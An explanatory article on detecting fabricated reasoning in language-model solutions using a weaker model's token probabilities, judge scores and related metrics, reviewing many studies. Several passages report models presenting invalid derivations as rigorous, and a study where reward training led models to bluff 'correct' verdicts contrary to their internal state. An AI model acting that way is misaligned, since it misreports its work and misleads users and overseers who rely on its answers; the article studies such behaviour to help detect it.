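# Detecting fabricated reasoning in language model solutions without a stronger judge

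## What fabricated reasoning is and what a weak model can measure

Language models answer questions in mathematics, physics and programming by writing out steps, which people treat, often rightly, as the reason to believe the answer. Reasoning is fabricated when the steps are presented as a valid derivation but do not support the conclusion. A step can be false, or not follow from anything before it, even when the text around it reads like competent work. The term applies whether or not the final answer is right, and whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

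Here is an invented case. Positive numbers a, b and c add up to 12, and the task is to find the largest possible value of their product abc. A model might write:

> The product abc and the condition a + b + c = 12 stay the same when any two letters are swapped. The maximum must therefore occur where all three numbers are equal. So a = b = c = 4, and the largest value is 64.

The answer, 64, is correct, but the reasoning in the second sentence is invalid. Symmetry does not force a maximum to occur where the numbers are equal. The same argument applied to a² + b² + c² gives a maximum of 48, although 10, 1 and 1 give 102. A valid solution needs a further fact about products, for instance that the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, which is 4 here. A grader who checked only the final answer would give this solution full marks.

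Suppose there is no answer key, no expert has time to look, and the only available checker is a model smaller than the solver (the model that wrote the solution). The smaller model may well miss the flaw, but it still assigns a probability to each word of the solution, to the verdict "correct", and to one solution given another. We need experiments to determine whether these probabilities are evidence about the reasoning, and the answer depends a good deal on which kind of failure we want to catch.

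### Three targets for a detector

A wrong final answer is the easiest failure to study, because anyone with an answer key can easily label thousands of solutions. A solution with a wrong answer can still look convincing. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, tested models on problems with an added red herring that left the verified answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by about twelve percentage points, and the wrong answers still came with a full, coherent derivation and more confidence than before.

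A right answer reached by invalid steps is harder to label, since somebody has to read the working. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, call such a solution a "false positive" and list four kinds of flaw: jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misread concepts. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies flaws more finely, based on the output of one small model. Its examples include cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and assuming a triangle is equilateral when the optimal case happens to be equilateral, which is much like the symmetry argument above. The "miracle steps" of the title are places where the correct expression appears after muddled working, without a derivation.

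Memory probably explains part of this. The researchers made the model answer without any working and searched for its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was on that list for 83% of problems with miracle steps, against 63% for the other false positives. This is a correlation, and 63% is not low, but it is consistent with the model recalling the answer and then writing a derivation that played no part in finding it.

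A solution written to mislead is the hardest of the three to establish, because that depends on what the solver had available when it wrote, which the text seldom shows. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) offer a behavioural test. They searched solutions to hard mathematics problems for clearly illogical steps that jump to a correct but unjustified conclusion. A step counted only if the solution never acknowledged the jump and the model, in a separate run, classified the same step as illogical. They call these steps "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", and they make a speculative answer look rigorously proven. The test does not show intent, because a direct question about one step may trigger a check that the model never made while solving the problem.

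The same researchers also found a failure that is visible only when two solutions are compared. They asked models 4,834 pairs of questions, each pair asking separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

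Training can produce something closer to outright bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn reward. When a model must say whether a program is correct, it can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. No test can confirm "correct". Suppose an unchecked "correct" earns reward b, a working counterexample earns r, and the model's counterexamples work with probability p. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" earns b for certain and an honest attempt earns pr on average, so training should favour bluffing whenever b exceeds pr. One of the coding models started at p = 0.735, so r had to be about 1.36 times b for the two to earn the same average reward.

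The prediction held up fairly well. Across seven conditions, all with small models, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed into bluffing, and runs below 1 generally did unless the model's counterexamples improved fast enough. Rewarding honesty too heavily also did damage. At a ratio of 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. On one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still recover the true verdict after honesty had collapsed. This is the closest the evidence here comes to showing a model whose output contradicts its own internals. But the researchers designed the reward to produce this behavior, and a coding bluff is only a verdict, with no derivation.

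Real cases can be less clear. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) took 30 mechanics problems and changed one value or assumption in each to make the situation impossible. Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, produced 90 replies, of which 12 failed to reject the problem. Eleven of those 12 stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem, and gave the status "solved". Such a reply would mislead a program that reads only the status field, but not a person who reads the whole reply. The available labels also seem to affect how often models reject a problem. When Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the defect and a reason. Rejections rose significantly in three of the models, though three of the four also solved fewer valid problems.

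### How often it happens

Estimates differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from what researchers count. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems from the MathOlympiadEval dataset. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but only 39.7% of all the solutions had sound reasoning, so about half of the right answers had a valid argument behind them. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 of 31 answers were right, and none of those 13 had sound reasoning. The models date from early 2025, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

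Newer models do better, though not uniformly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for invalid shortcuts such as guessing, recalling a formula that the problem asks the model to derive, or stopping a search at the first candidate that fits. The share of solutions with a shortcut was 2.2% for textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. On the harder material, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share of shortcuts among answers marked correct, at 8.2%. GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference point, had the highest, at 44.1%.

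These figures are uncertain because a panel of frontier models did the flagging. Ren and colleagues describe the rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed, but it also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts called clean. A detector with those error rates overcounts whenever the true share is below about 30%, so the reported rates could be too high or too low (the 2.2% on textbook problems suggests that false alarms are much rarer on easy material). A shortcut in their sense also need not be fabricated. In one of their examples, a model finds six consecutive primes with a given product by testing numbers near the sixth root. This avoids the number theory the problem was supposed to test, but if the primes multiply to the given product, the answer is proved.

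*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) is at the other extreme. It covers 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of these solutions, 130 were clean, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with an error in the working. Most of the 24 errors were harmless because they were in abandoned or repaired attempts or side remarks, or were numerical slips that didn't change the conclusion. Only two broke the argument. One was in a solution to a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted. The model argued that the *amplitude* goes down and answered "down", which happened to be right.

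Two broken arguments in 154 right answers is a much lower rate than one in two. The studies differ in their subjects and models, and also in their rules for judging a solution. Guo and colleagues accept a solution only if every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is incomplete. The symmetry argument fails the stricter rule but might well pass the looser one, since the claim it makes without enough justification is true. Anyone quoting a rate of fabricated reasoning should say which rule was used.

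In the physics data, 83 of the 107 solutions with an error also had a wrong answer. A method could therefore score fairly well overall by catching only wrong answers, even if it could not detect a bad argument behind a right one. This is why some researchers test graders on solutions that have right answers but flaws planted in the reasoning.

### Checking without a stronger judge

The obvious way to detect fabricated reasoning is to have a better model check the solution, but sometimes the solver is already the most capable model available. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) points out that solutions get harder to verify as models take on harder problems. Among the proposed responses, it lists games in which a capable prover must write solutions that a less capable verifier can check.

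Answer keys and experts also have limits. Research problems have no key, and published keys can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and judged the reference answer incorrect or unphysical in 16. In their pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

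A weak model is one that is no more capable than the solver, and it is often much smaller. A model with 70 billion parameters is weak when it checks the work of GPT-5.5. Simply asking a weak model for its opinion can give poor results. On research-level mathematics, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 judges scored 53% of wrong solutions above their own average for the question. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked judges of 2 to 26 billion parameters whether the answer followed. The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions. Some of these passes are defensible, because the question was whether the answer follows, and a reader can often fill in a missing step. But one judge, Qwen2.5-3B, returned "VALID" for 148 of 150 such solutions, so its verdicts carried hardly any information.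 The probability it assigned to that word might still vary between solutions, which is a reason to look at probabilities.

### The quantities

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If another model has written a solution to a problem, the language model can read both and compute the probability of each token in the solution, given the text before that token.

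The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, so the log-likelihood is −3.22. This is also the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, 0.04. An extra token can never raise the sum, so long solutions tend to have low log-likelihoods whatever their quality. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the per-token log-likelihood, here −1.07.

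Perplexity is the exponential of minus the per-token log-likelihood, so it carries the same information. In the example it is e^1.07, or about 2.9, so the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means less surprising text. Neither perplexity nor log-likelihood measures truth directly. "The maximum must therefore occur where all three numbers are equal" is a stock phrase, and a weak model could easily assign it a higher probability than a careful proof.

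Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Suppose a and b each have probability 0.2. If they are independent, both occur with probability 0.04 and the PMI is zero. If both occur with probability 0.1, which is 2.5 times as high, the PMI is log 2.5, or 0.92. If both occur with probability 0.01, the PMI is −1.39. Since P(a, b) = P(a) P(b | a), the PMI also equals log P(b | a) − log P(b), the rise in the log-probability of b once a is known. This form is the practical one for texts. If a solution has a log-likelihood of −120 on its own and −90 with another text in the context, the PMI is 30. The definition is symmetric in a and b, but a language model processes text in one order, so swapping the two can change the estimate.

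A detector's AUROC, the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that it ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three correct solutions have per-token log-likelihoods of −1.0, −1.4 and −2.0, and two wrong ones have −1.2 and −2.5, the correct solution scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong solution. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

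Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the physics solutions without the reference answers and asked each model how confident it was that the solution contained an error. The weaker models' stated confidence ranked erroneous solutions above clean ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 for Qwen3-32B, 0.54 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.57 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.90 for Fable 5. The result doesn't show whether the models' underlying probabilities would have done better than the confidences they wrote down.

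A detector with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 solutions are fabricated, and a detector flags 80% of the fabricated ones and 20% of the sound ones, then 180 of its 260 flags are wrong. Computing an AUROC also requires labels, so every published figure comes from problems where an answer key or an expert was available. Applying these figures to problems that have neither is an extrapolation.

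### What access each score needs

| Score | What the weak model must supply | Solutions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood or perplexity | The probability of every token in a text it did not write | One |
| Judge score: how strongly it favours "correct" over "incorrect" | The probabilities of the two verdict words at one position | One |
| PMI between two solutions | The probability of every token in one solution, with and without the other in the context | Two |
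| Agreement among final answers | Nothing | Several samples from the solver |

The probabilities come from the weak model, so the method needs only the solver's text, and the solver can be a closed model. A small model with public weights can run on one's own hardware and provide every probability. Hosted models are harder to use as the weak model. Many return probabilities only for tokens they generate themselves, which is enough for a judge score but not for the log-likelihood of another model's solution, and some return none.

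With text alone, one can still roughly estimate the probability of a "correct" verdict by asking for the verdict many times and counting. But if that probability is 0.97, ten repeats will all come back "correct" about 74% of the time, which is also the usual result at 0.999.

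## How probable the weak model finds a solution

The weak model can compute a log-likelihood score for a solution in one pass. The hope is that a model will assign low probability to an invented step it did not write. Experiments support this fairly well for answers of a few words. The evidence for whole derivations is much more limited, and most of it comes from second models that were stronger than the solver.

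### Computing the score

The weak model takes the problem followed by the solution as one text. A single forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the network, gives the probability of each token in the solution. The log-likelihood is then averaged over the solution's tokens only.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turn this average into cross-model perplexity (CMP):

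CMP(x, y) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the problem, y is the solver's answer, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the second model's probability. A high CMP marks the answer as probably wrong. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, so the CMP is high.

The same pass also yields cross-model entropy (CME):

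CME(x, y) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. CME therefore measures how uncertain the second model is at each position, regardless of which token the solver wrote. Suppose the second model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the solver wrote the one with 0.1. The surprise, −log 0.1, is 2.30, but the entropy is only 0.33. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, the surprise and the entropy are both 2.30. CMP doesn't distinguish between these cases, even though the model gives a different token a probability of 0.9 in the first.

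### What a second model adds

The solver's own probabilities don't reliably reveal its confident mistakes. In this study the solver always wrote its most probable token, so its text had low perplexity whether it was right or wrong. A model from another family has different training data and tends to make different mistakes. It will assign a low probability to the solver's wrong token if it has learned the correct fact, but the score will miss mistakes that both models have learned.

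Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They used up to 2,000 questions from each dataset and compared the two cross-model scores with the solver's own entropy and perplexity. The table gives the average AUROC over 14 or 15 pairs of models.

| Dataset | What the solver wrote | CMP | CME | Solver's entropy | Solver's perplexity |
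|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | At most 5 tokens | 0.727 | 0.625 | 0.595 | 0.607 |
| TriviaQA, with a source passage | At most 8 tokens | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.732 | 0.658 |
| TriviaQA, without a passage | At most 8 tokens | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | A derivation of at most 256 tokens | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.533 |

The clearest win, on MMLU, has little to do with reading reasoning. Each MMLU answer is a single letter, so CMP is roughly one divided by the probability that the second model gives that letter, and it mostly measures whether the second model would have chosen the same answer. Gorbett and Jana also had the second model answer the questions itself and checked whether the two answers matched. On the model pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, this check had an AUROC of 0.756 on MMLU, almost the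 same as CMP's 0.749.

On GSM8K, the only dataset with derivations, checking for a match gave 0.898, while CMP gave 0.623. A second model that solved the problem provided much better evidence than one that only read the solver's working, but this works only if the second model can solve the problem.

The GSM8K average includes four pairs with a tiny Gemma solver that got 5% of the problems right, and CMP ranked its solutions at about chance. Without those pairs, CMP averages 0.66 and the solver's entropy 0.63, so using the second model adds about 0.03. CMP can still be useful for sorting solutions. With Llama-3-8B checking Mistral-7B, CMP had an AUROC of 0.70, and accuracy differed by 50 percentage points between the fifths it ranked best and worst. All these figures are for detecting wrong final answers, so a right answer with invalid steps counts as correct.

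Results on harder problems are less encouraging. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, sampled whole solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B and picked the one to which the much larger Qwen2.5-32B gave the highest per-token log-likelihood. On GSM8K, with 32 samples per problem, the chosen solution was right 80.7% of the time, slightly better than the 79.7% from a majority vote over the final answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method's accuracy fell from 55.8% with 8 samples to 52.6% with 32, while the majority vote's rose from 56.6% to 63.0%. A single solution sampled from the small model was right 52.8% of the time.

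Chegini and Feizi argue that the problem is timing rather than the scorer, because the small model has already followed wrong paths by the time the large model scores the finished solutions. Timing can't fully explain the result, since at least one of the 32 solutions had the right answer on 83.8% of the MATH problems, and the large model often ranked a wrong solution above a correct one. A bigger pool also contains more wrong solutions that might happen to read very smoothly, which could be why accuracy fell as the pool grew.

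### When the second model is not stronger

Gorbett and Jana tested no pair in which the second model was less accurate than the solver. This is the study's most important gap for detecting fabricated reasoning without a stronger judge. The closest they came was five pairs whose accuracies were within about three percentage points of each other, all on short answers. In all five, CMP did worse than the solver's own entropy, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.62 for CMP and 0.59 to 0.85 for entropy. The lowest, 0.42, was for Mistral-7B checked by Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA and is worse than guessing.

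Gorbett and Jana are more hopeful about MMLU, concluding that diversity between model families is enough because they found almost no correlation (0.12) between CMP's AUROC and the second model's lead in accuracy. But their calculation leaves out the two most evenly matched MMLU pairs, on which CMP scored only 0.58. Including them raises the rank correlation to about 0.32, which is still not statistically significant with 15 pairs. The best MMLU result, 0.896, came from two models of the same size, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen was 15 points more accurate. So a modest lead can be enough on multiple-choice questions, but it is unclear how well CMP works when the second model is equally or less accurate.

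Older work used weaker models more freely, though on prose and short answers rather than derivations. Its results conflict:

- Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, checked 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written about people. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing gives 0.73 on this data. GPT-3's own average surprise scored 0.83 and that of LLaMA-30B only 0.75. Two other open models, GPT-NeoX and OPT-30B, were near guessing.
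- *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that it hardly mattered which model supplied the probabilities. The small text-curie-001 did about as well as the much larger text-davinci-003.
- Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, found that small models could be better. On question answering, a classifier using probabilities from BART, a small older model, was right 95% of the time, against 73% with LLaMA-2-Chat-7B.

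The models compared in *Chainpoll* all came from OpenAI, as did the solver, so similar training may have mattered more than size. The result from Quevedo and colleagues has a more serious problem, which is that their classifier, trained on labelled examples, probably learned to recognise how the benchmark's false answers were written. With BART, it did just as well (96%) when BART never saw the question, so it can't have been checking whether the answer fit the question. On summaries, one classifier reached 99% without the source text.

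### Fluent errors and unfamiliar proofs

Language models produce their errors by choosing likely tokens, so another language model may well assign those tokens high probability too. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives some evidence of this in mathematical working. Qwen3-8B gave an average probability of 0.11 to erroneous steps written by students and 0.33 to those written by language models, and two probe models from other families showed a difference in the same direction. The comparison covers only erroneous steps, so it does not give a detection rate, but it suggests that a surprise score would catch a student's mistake more easily than a model's.

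Averaging over the whole solution makes a bad step even harder to detect. Suppose a solution has 400 tokens and its argument breaks at one of them. The weak model gives that token a probability of 0.001, whereas it would have given a sound continuation 0.9. The average surprise per token rises by only 0.017 nats and perplexity by less than 2%, which ordinary variation in wording would easily hide.

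Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result for a large class of Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In their simplest example, a model must copy a string of bits, and it copies long strings of zeros with near certainty. Changing the last bit to a one affects the model's output less as the string gets longer, so beyond some length the model still writes a zero at the end. Log-perplexity is an average over all tokens, so this one error counts for less as the string grows, and the log-perplexity of the correct string approaches zero, its best possible value, even though the model fails to produce that string.

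Experiments with a small Transformer and, less cleanly, with Gemma 3 4B confirmed the trend. The theorem is about a model's performance on its own task, so it doesn't directly cover a weak model reading someone else's solution, but the arithmetic of the average applies to both.

An obvious fix is to use the most surprising token instead of the average over all tokens. Manakul and colleagues took the most surprising token in each sentence and averaged these scores over the passage. With GPT-3's own probabilities, the result had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings of inaccuracy. With LLaMA-30B's probabilities, the correlation was −0.23, so passages with more surprising tokens tended to be rated more accurate.

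That result points to the opposite failure, in which a correct text gets a low probability because it is unfamiliar. To explain why other open models did little better than guessing, Manakul and colleagues suggested that even common tokens become improbable if a text's style differs from what the second model would write. Gorbett and Jana report that CMP can likewise penalise an answer's wording when the second model would have phrased it differently. They consider CME more robust to this. In *SelfCheckGPT*, LLaMA-30B's average entropy also did better than its average surprise, 0.81 against 0.75.

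In mathematics the unfamiliar part may be the idea itself. Take the earlier problem of maximising abc when three positive numbers add up to 12. Here is a correct proof that 64 is the limit:

> For every positive x, ln x ≤ x/4 − 1 + ln 4. Adding this up for a, b and c gives ln(abc) ≤ 3 − 3 + 3 ln 4 = ln 64.

Nothing in the problem leads up to that inequality, so a small model could easily assign it a lower probability than the stock phrases of the symmetry argument. Correct solutions to harder problems will need steps like this more often.

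### Subtracting the answer's own probability

Some texts are probable after almost any question. One correction is to measure how much the question raises the answer's probability. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) uses an early version of this, comparing a model given a source text with one that is not. If the model without the source predicts a token better, the source probably does not support that token.

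Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to answers. The inspiration was a family of schemes that reward people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than expected. For a response r to a question q, the score is the ratio P(r|q) / P(r|"?"), where the denominator is the probability of the response after a bare question mark. In logarithms this is:

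log P(r|q) − log P(r|"?")

If P(r|"?") fairly estimates how probable the response is in general, the score is the PMI between the question and the response. In Goel's example, the question is which Dutch city has the headquarters of the government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Amsterdam" a probability of 0.5 after the question and 0.01 after a bare question mark, while it gives "The Hague" 0.3 after the question and 0.001 after the question mark. Plain probability selects Amsterdam. The log ratios are 3.9 for Amsterdam and 5.7 for The Hague, so the corrected score selects the right answer.

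Goel tested GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Each question comes with a list of short answers, and the method had to select a correct one. Using the ratio instead of plain probability raised accuracy from 34% to 58% for LLaMA-2 7B and from 36% to 52% for GPT-2 XL.

There are two reasons to discount these gains. First, dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens already brought the LLaMA-2 models' accuracy to between 51% and 55%, so the ratio added only four to seven points. Second, TruthfulQA favours unusual answers by design. Goel noticed that giving still more weight to an answer's rarity, almost to the point of ignoring the question, could appear to work even better. On StoryCloze, where a model chooses between two endings to a short story, the ratio beat plain probability by five to nine points. On COPA,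 which asks for the more plausible cause or effect, it made little difference to most models. Neither of these datasets was designed to mislead language models, so these results are less suspect.

The worst result for our purposes came from the category "Logical Falsehood", which includes questions such as whether all real numbers are real numbers. LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy fell from 86% to 29%. A likely reason is that an absurd statement is even rarer in ordinary text than a true one, so dividing by its general probability raises its score. Goel suggests requiring an answer to have a minimum probability given the question, but the threshold would need tuning.

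Goel's results all concern short answers, and the same subtraction may work less well on a derivation because a solution usually begins by restating the problem. The later tokens then have that information in context even without the question, so their probabilities with and without it should be nearly equal. Most of the difference would come from the opening lines. In the symmetry argument, the first sentence already contains both abc and a + b + c = 12, so the sentence with the invalid inference would add little to the score. The score would mainly measure whether the solution is about the right problem.

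Later tests on whole derivations have had mixed results, and they subtract something other than the probability after a question mark. Chegini and Feizi subtracted the small model's log-likelihood from the large model's, which favours text to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the small one does. Averaged over their datasets, this improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for one pair of models and 2.2 for another, compared with using the large model's likelihood alone. But they used this difference to choose 20-token pieces while the small model was still writing, and computing it requires a stronger model.

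Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, had Qwen3-1.7B score its own solutions to MATH problems. Comparing a solution's probability with and without a passage of preliminary reasoning in the context gave the weakest of the four kinds of score they tried. Ordinary perplexity was not much better, ranking solutions weakly for the base model and hardly at all for the instruction-tuned version.

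Another approach is to measure how probable the reasoning is given both the problem and the solver's final answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses this per-token log-likelihood to check solutions without an answer key. The method requires a model trained for the purpose, and the researchers expect the score to track correctness because that training includes a contrastive term. An ordinary weak model has not had this training, and might assign the symmetry argument an even higher probability when given the answer 64.

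## Asking the weak model for a verdict

A log-likelihood measures how closely a solution resembles what the weak model would have written. Another method is to ask the weak model whether the solution is correct and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies. The resulting judge score has ranked solutions to mathematics problems fairly well, even when small models judged their own work. Its main weakness is that a full derivation, right or wrong, often makes a weak judge much more likely to accept the answer.

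### Reading the verdict from probabilities

The prompt contains the problem x and the solution y, and ends by asking for one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The judge score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words at the next position:

s(x, y) = log P("correct" | x, y) − log P("incorrect" | x, y)

The model doesn't have to write anything, so one forward pass is enough. A score of zero means the two verdicts are equally probable, and a positive score means "correct" is more probable. Tokenizers usually have several versions of each word, such as capitalized and lowercase, and one should add up their probabilities before taking the logarithm.

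Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, score each solution by P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)). If p is that fraction, then s = log(p / (1 − p)), so both scores rank solutions in the same order. They had three open models solve problems from GSM8K and MATH and then judge their own solutions. The AUROCs on the two datasets were 0.87 and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.85 and 0.82 for Gemma 3 12B, and 0.70 on both for Llama-3.1-8B. Cross-model perplexity averaged 0.62 on GSM8K in Gorbett and Jana's experiments, which used different models. The labels record only whether the final answer was right, so a judge could reach these AUROCs by checking the answer without checking the reasoning.

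The method assumes that the model would begin its reply with a verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this on five small judges that had to choose the better of two responses. The prompt asked for exactly one character, but on technical questions three Qwen3 models would still have started with something else for 12% to 49% of the pairs, depending on the model and the labels. Comparing the two verdict tokens anyway selected whichever response came first for about 90% of those pairs. This hardly changed accuracy in most conditions, because the judges were near chance on such pairs even when they wrote a full reply.

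A verdict on a single solution has no first and second position, but the model could still default to "correct" in the same way. For this reason, it helps to record the total probability of the two verdict words as well as the score. If "correct" has probability 0.004 and "incorrect" has 0.001, the score is 1.39, the same as for 0.8 and 0.2, but in the first case the model would almost certainly have written something else.

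### Correcting for a default leaning

Language models tend to accept too readily. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* collected 4,800 judgments of truth from eight models and found a bias toward "true". The bias was weaker in reasoning models but still stronger than in people. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong, mostly by accepting something it should have rejected.

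One way to estimate the leaning is to leave the solution blank, compute the score again, and subtract it:

corrected score = s(x, y) − s(x, blank)

This is the difference between two PMIs, if the blank fairly represents having no solution. It is how much the solution raises the log-probability of "correct" minus how much it raises the log-probability of "incorrect".

Suppose a weak model judges the earlier symmetry argument, which reaches the right maximum of abc through an invalid step. The table gives invented probabilities for three wordings of the question, with "correct" first in each pair.

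| Question | With the solution | Score | With a blank | Score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution correct or incorrect? | 0.72, 0.18 | 1.39 | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Is this proof correct or incorrect? | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.20, 0.60 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| A student wrote this. Grade it correct or incorrect. | 0.80, 0.10 | 2.08 | 0.75, 0.15 | 1.61 | 0.47 |

For the same text, the raw scores range from 0 to 2.08, while the corrected scores range from 0.47 to 1.10 and average 0.85. Averaging over wordings keeps any one phrase from deciding the result. The corrected average is still positive, so this judge would mildly favour an invalid argument. The correction can remove bias from the prompt, but it can't make the model better at mathematics.

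When solutions to the same problem are judged with the same wordings, the subtraction takes the same amount off every score, so it can't change their order. It matters for comparing solutions to different problems or applying a fixed cut-off.

A blank solution is also an odd thing to judge, since the sensible verdict is "incorrect". Models may also treat empty input differently from ordinary text. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when given pairs of identical responses, Llama-3.1-8B called all 40 pairs of ordinary text a tie but stated a preference in all 80 calls where both responses were empty or contained only spaces. Those 80 calls repeated just two prompts, so they don't establish a general rate. Still, it would be sensible to try a placeholder such as "solution omitted" as well and see whether the corrected scores change much.

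### Written ratings and reasoning first

The usual alternative is to have the judge write a grade. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for scoring model answers, offers four formats: correct or incorrect; correct, incorrect or uncertain; any number from 0 to 1; and a five-point scale. A written grade works with any hosted model, but if the judge writes 0.9 for most solutions, its grades can't be used to rank them.

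*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares a judge's most probable grade, which it would normally write, with the average of all possible grades weighted by their probabilities. The weighted average matched human preferences better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B graded responses one at a time from 1 to 9, its most probable grades tied on 35% of the pairs in one benchmark. The weighted average selected the preferred response in 69% of those ties, so the probabilities contained information missing from the written grades. The benchmarks measure preferences between responses, which is a looser test than whether a derivation is valid.

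Letting the judge reason first had mixed effects in the same experiments. On single responses, Llama-3.1-8B's weighted average was right 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to the judge committing to one line of reasoning, which concentrates most of the probability on a few grades. But reasoning first usually helped small judges choose the better of two responses, sometimes by a large margin. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), which had a model rate short continuations of text, found that the ratings agreed more closely with people's when the score came before the explanation. This order also cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10.

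Reasoning before the verdict can help a judge of mathematics, because some errors are hard to find without writing out a calculation. One can still read the probabilities of the judge's verdict words afterwards, but they depend on the particular reasoning it happened to write. Sampling several pieces of reasoning and averaging the scores should give a steadier result, but it takes several times as much compute.

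### When judging is easier than solving

A weak model can sometimes judge work that it couldn't have produced. For example, the earlier proof that abc is at most 64 used the inequality ln x ≤ x/4 − 1 + ln 4. A model that wouldn't have thought of this inequality may still be able to check it, because it only needs to know that a concave curve never rises above its tangent lines, here the tangent at x = 4.

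Whether judging a solution is easier than producing one depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many acceptable answers, producing one can be easier than deciding whether an arbitrary answer is acceptable. This is often true of proofs, because a solver needs to find only one valid proof, while a judge has to assess whatever the solver wrote, including a wrong proof made of plausible steps.

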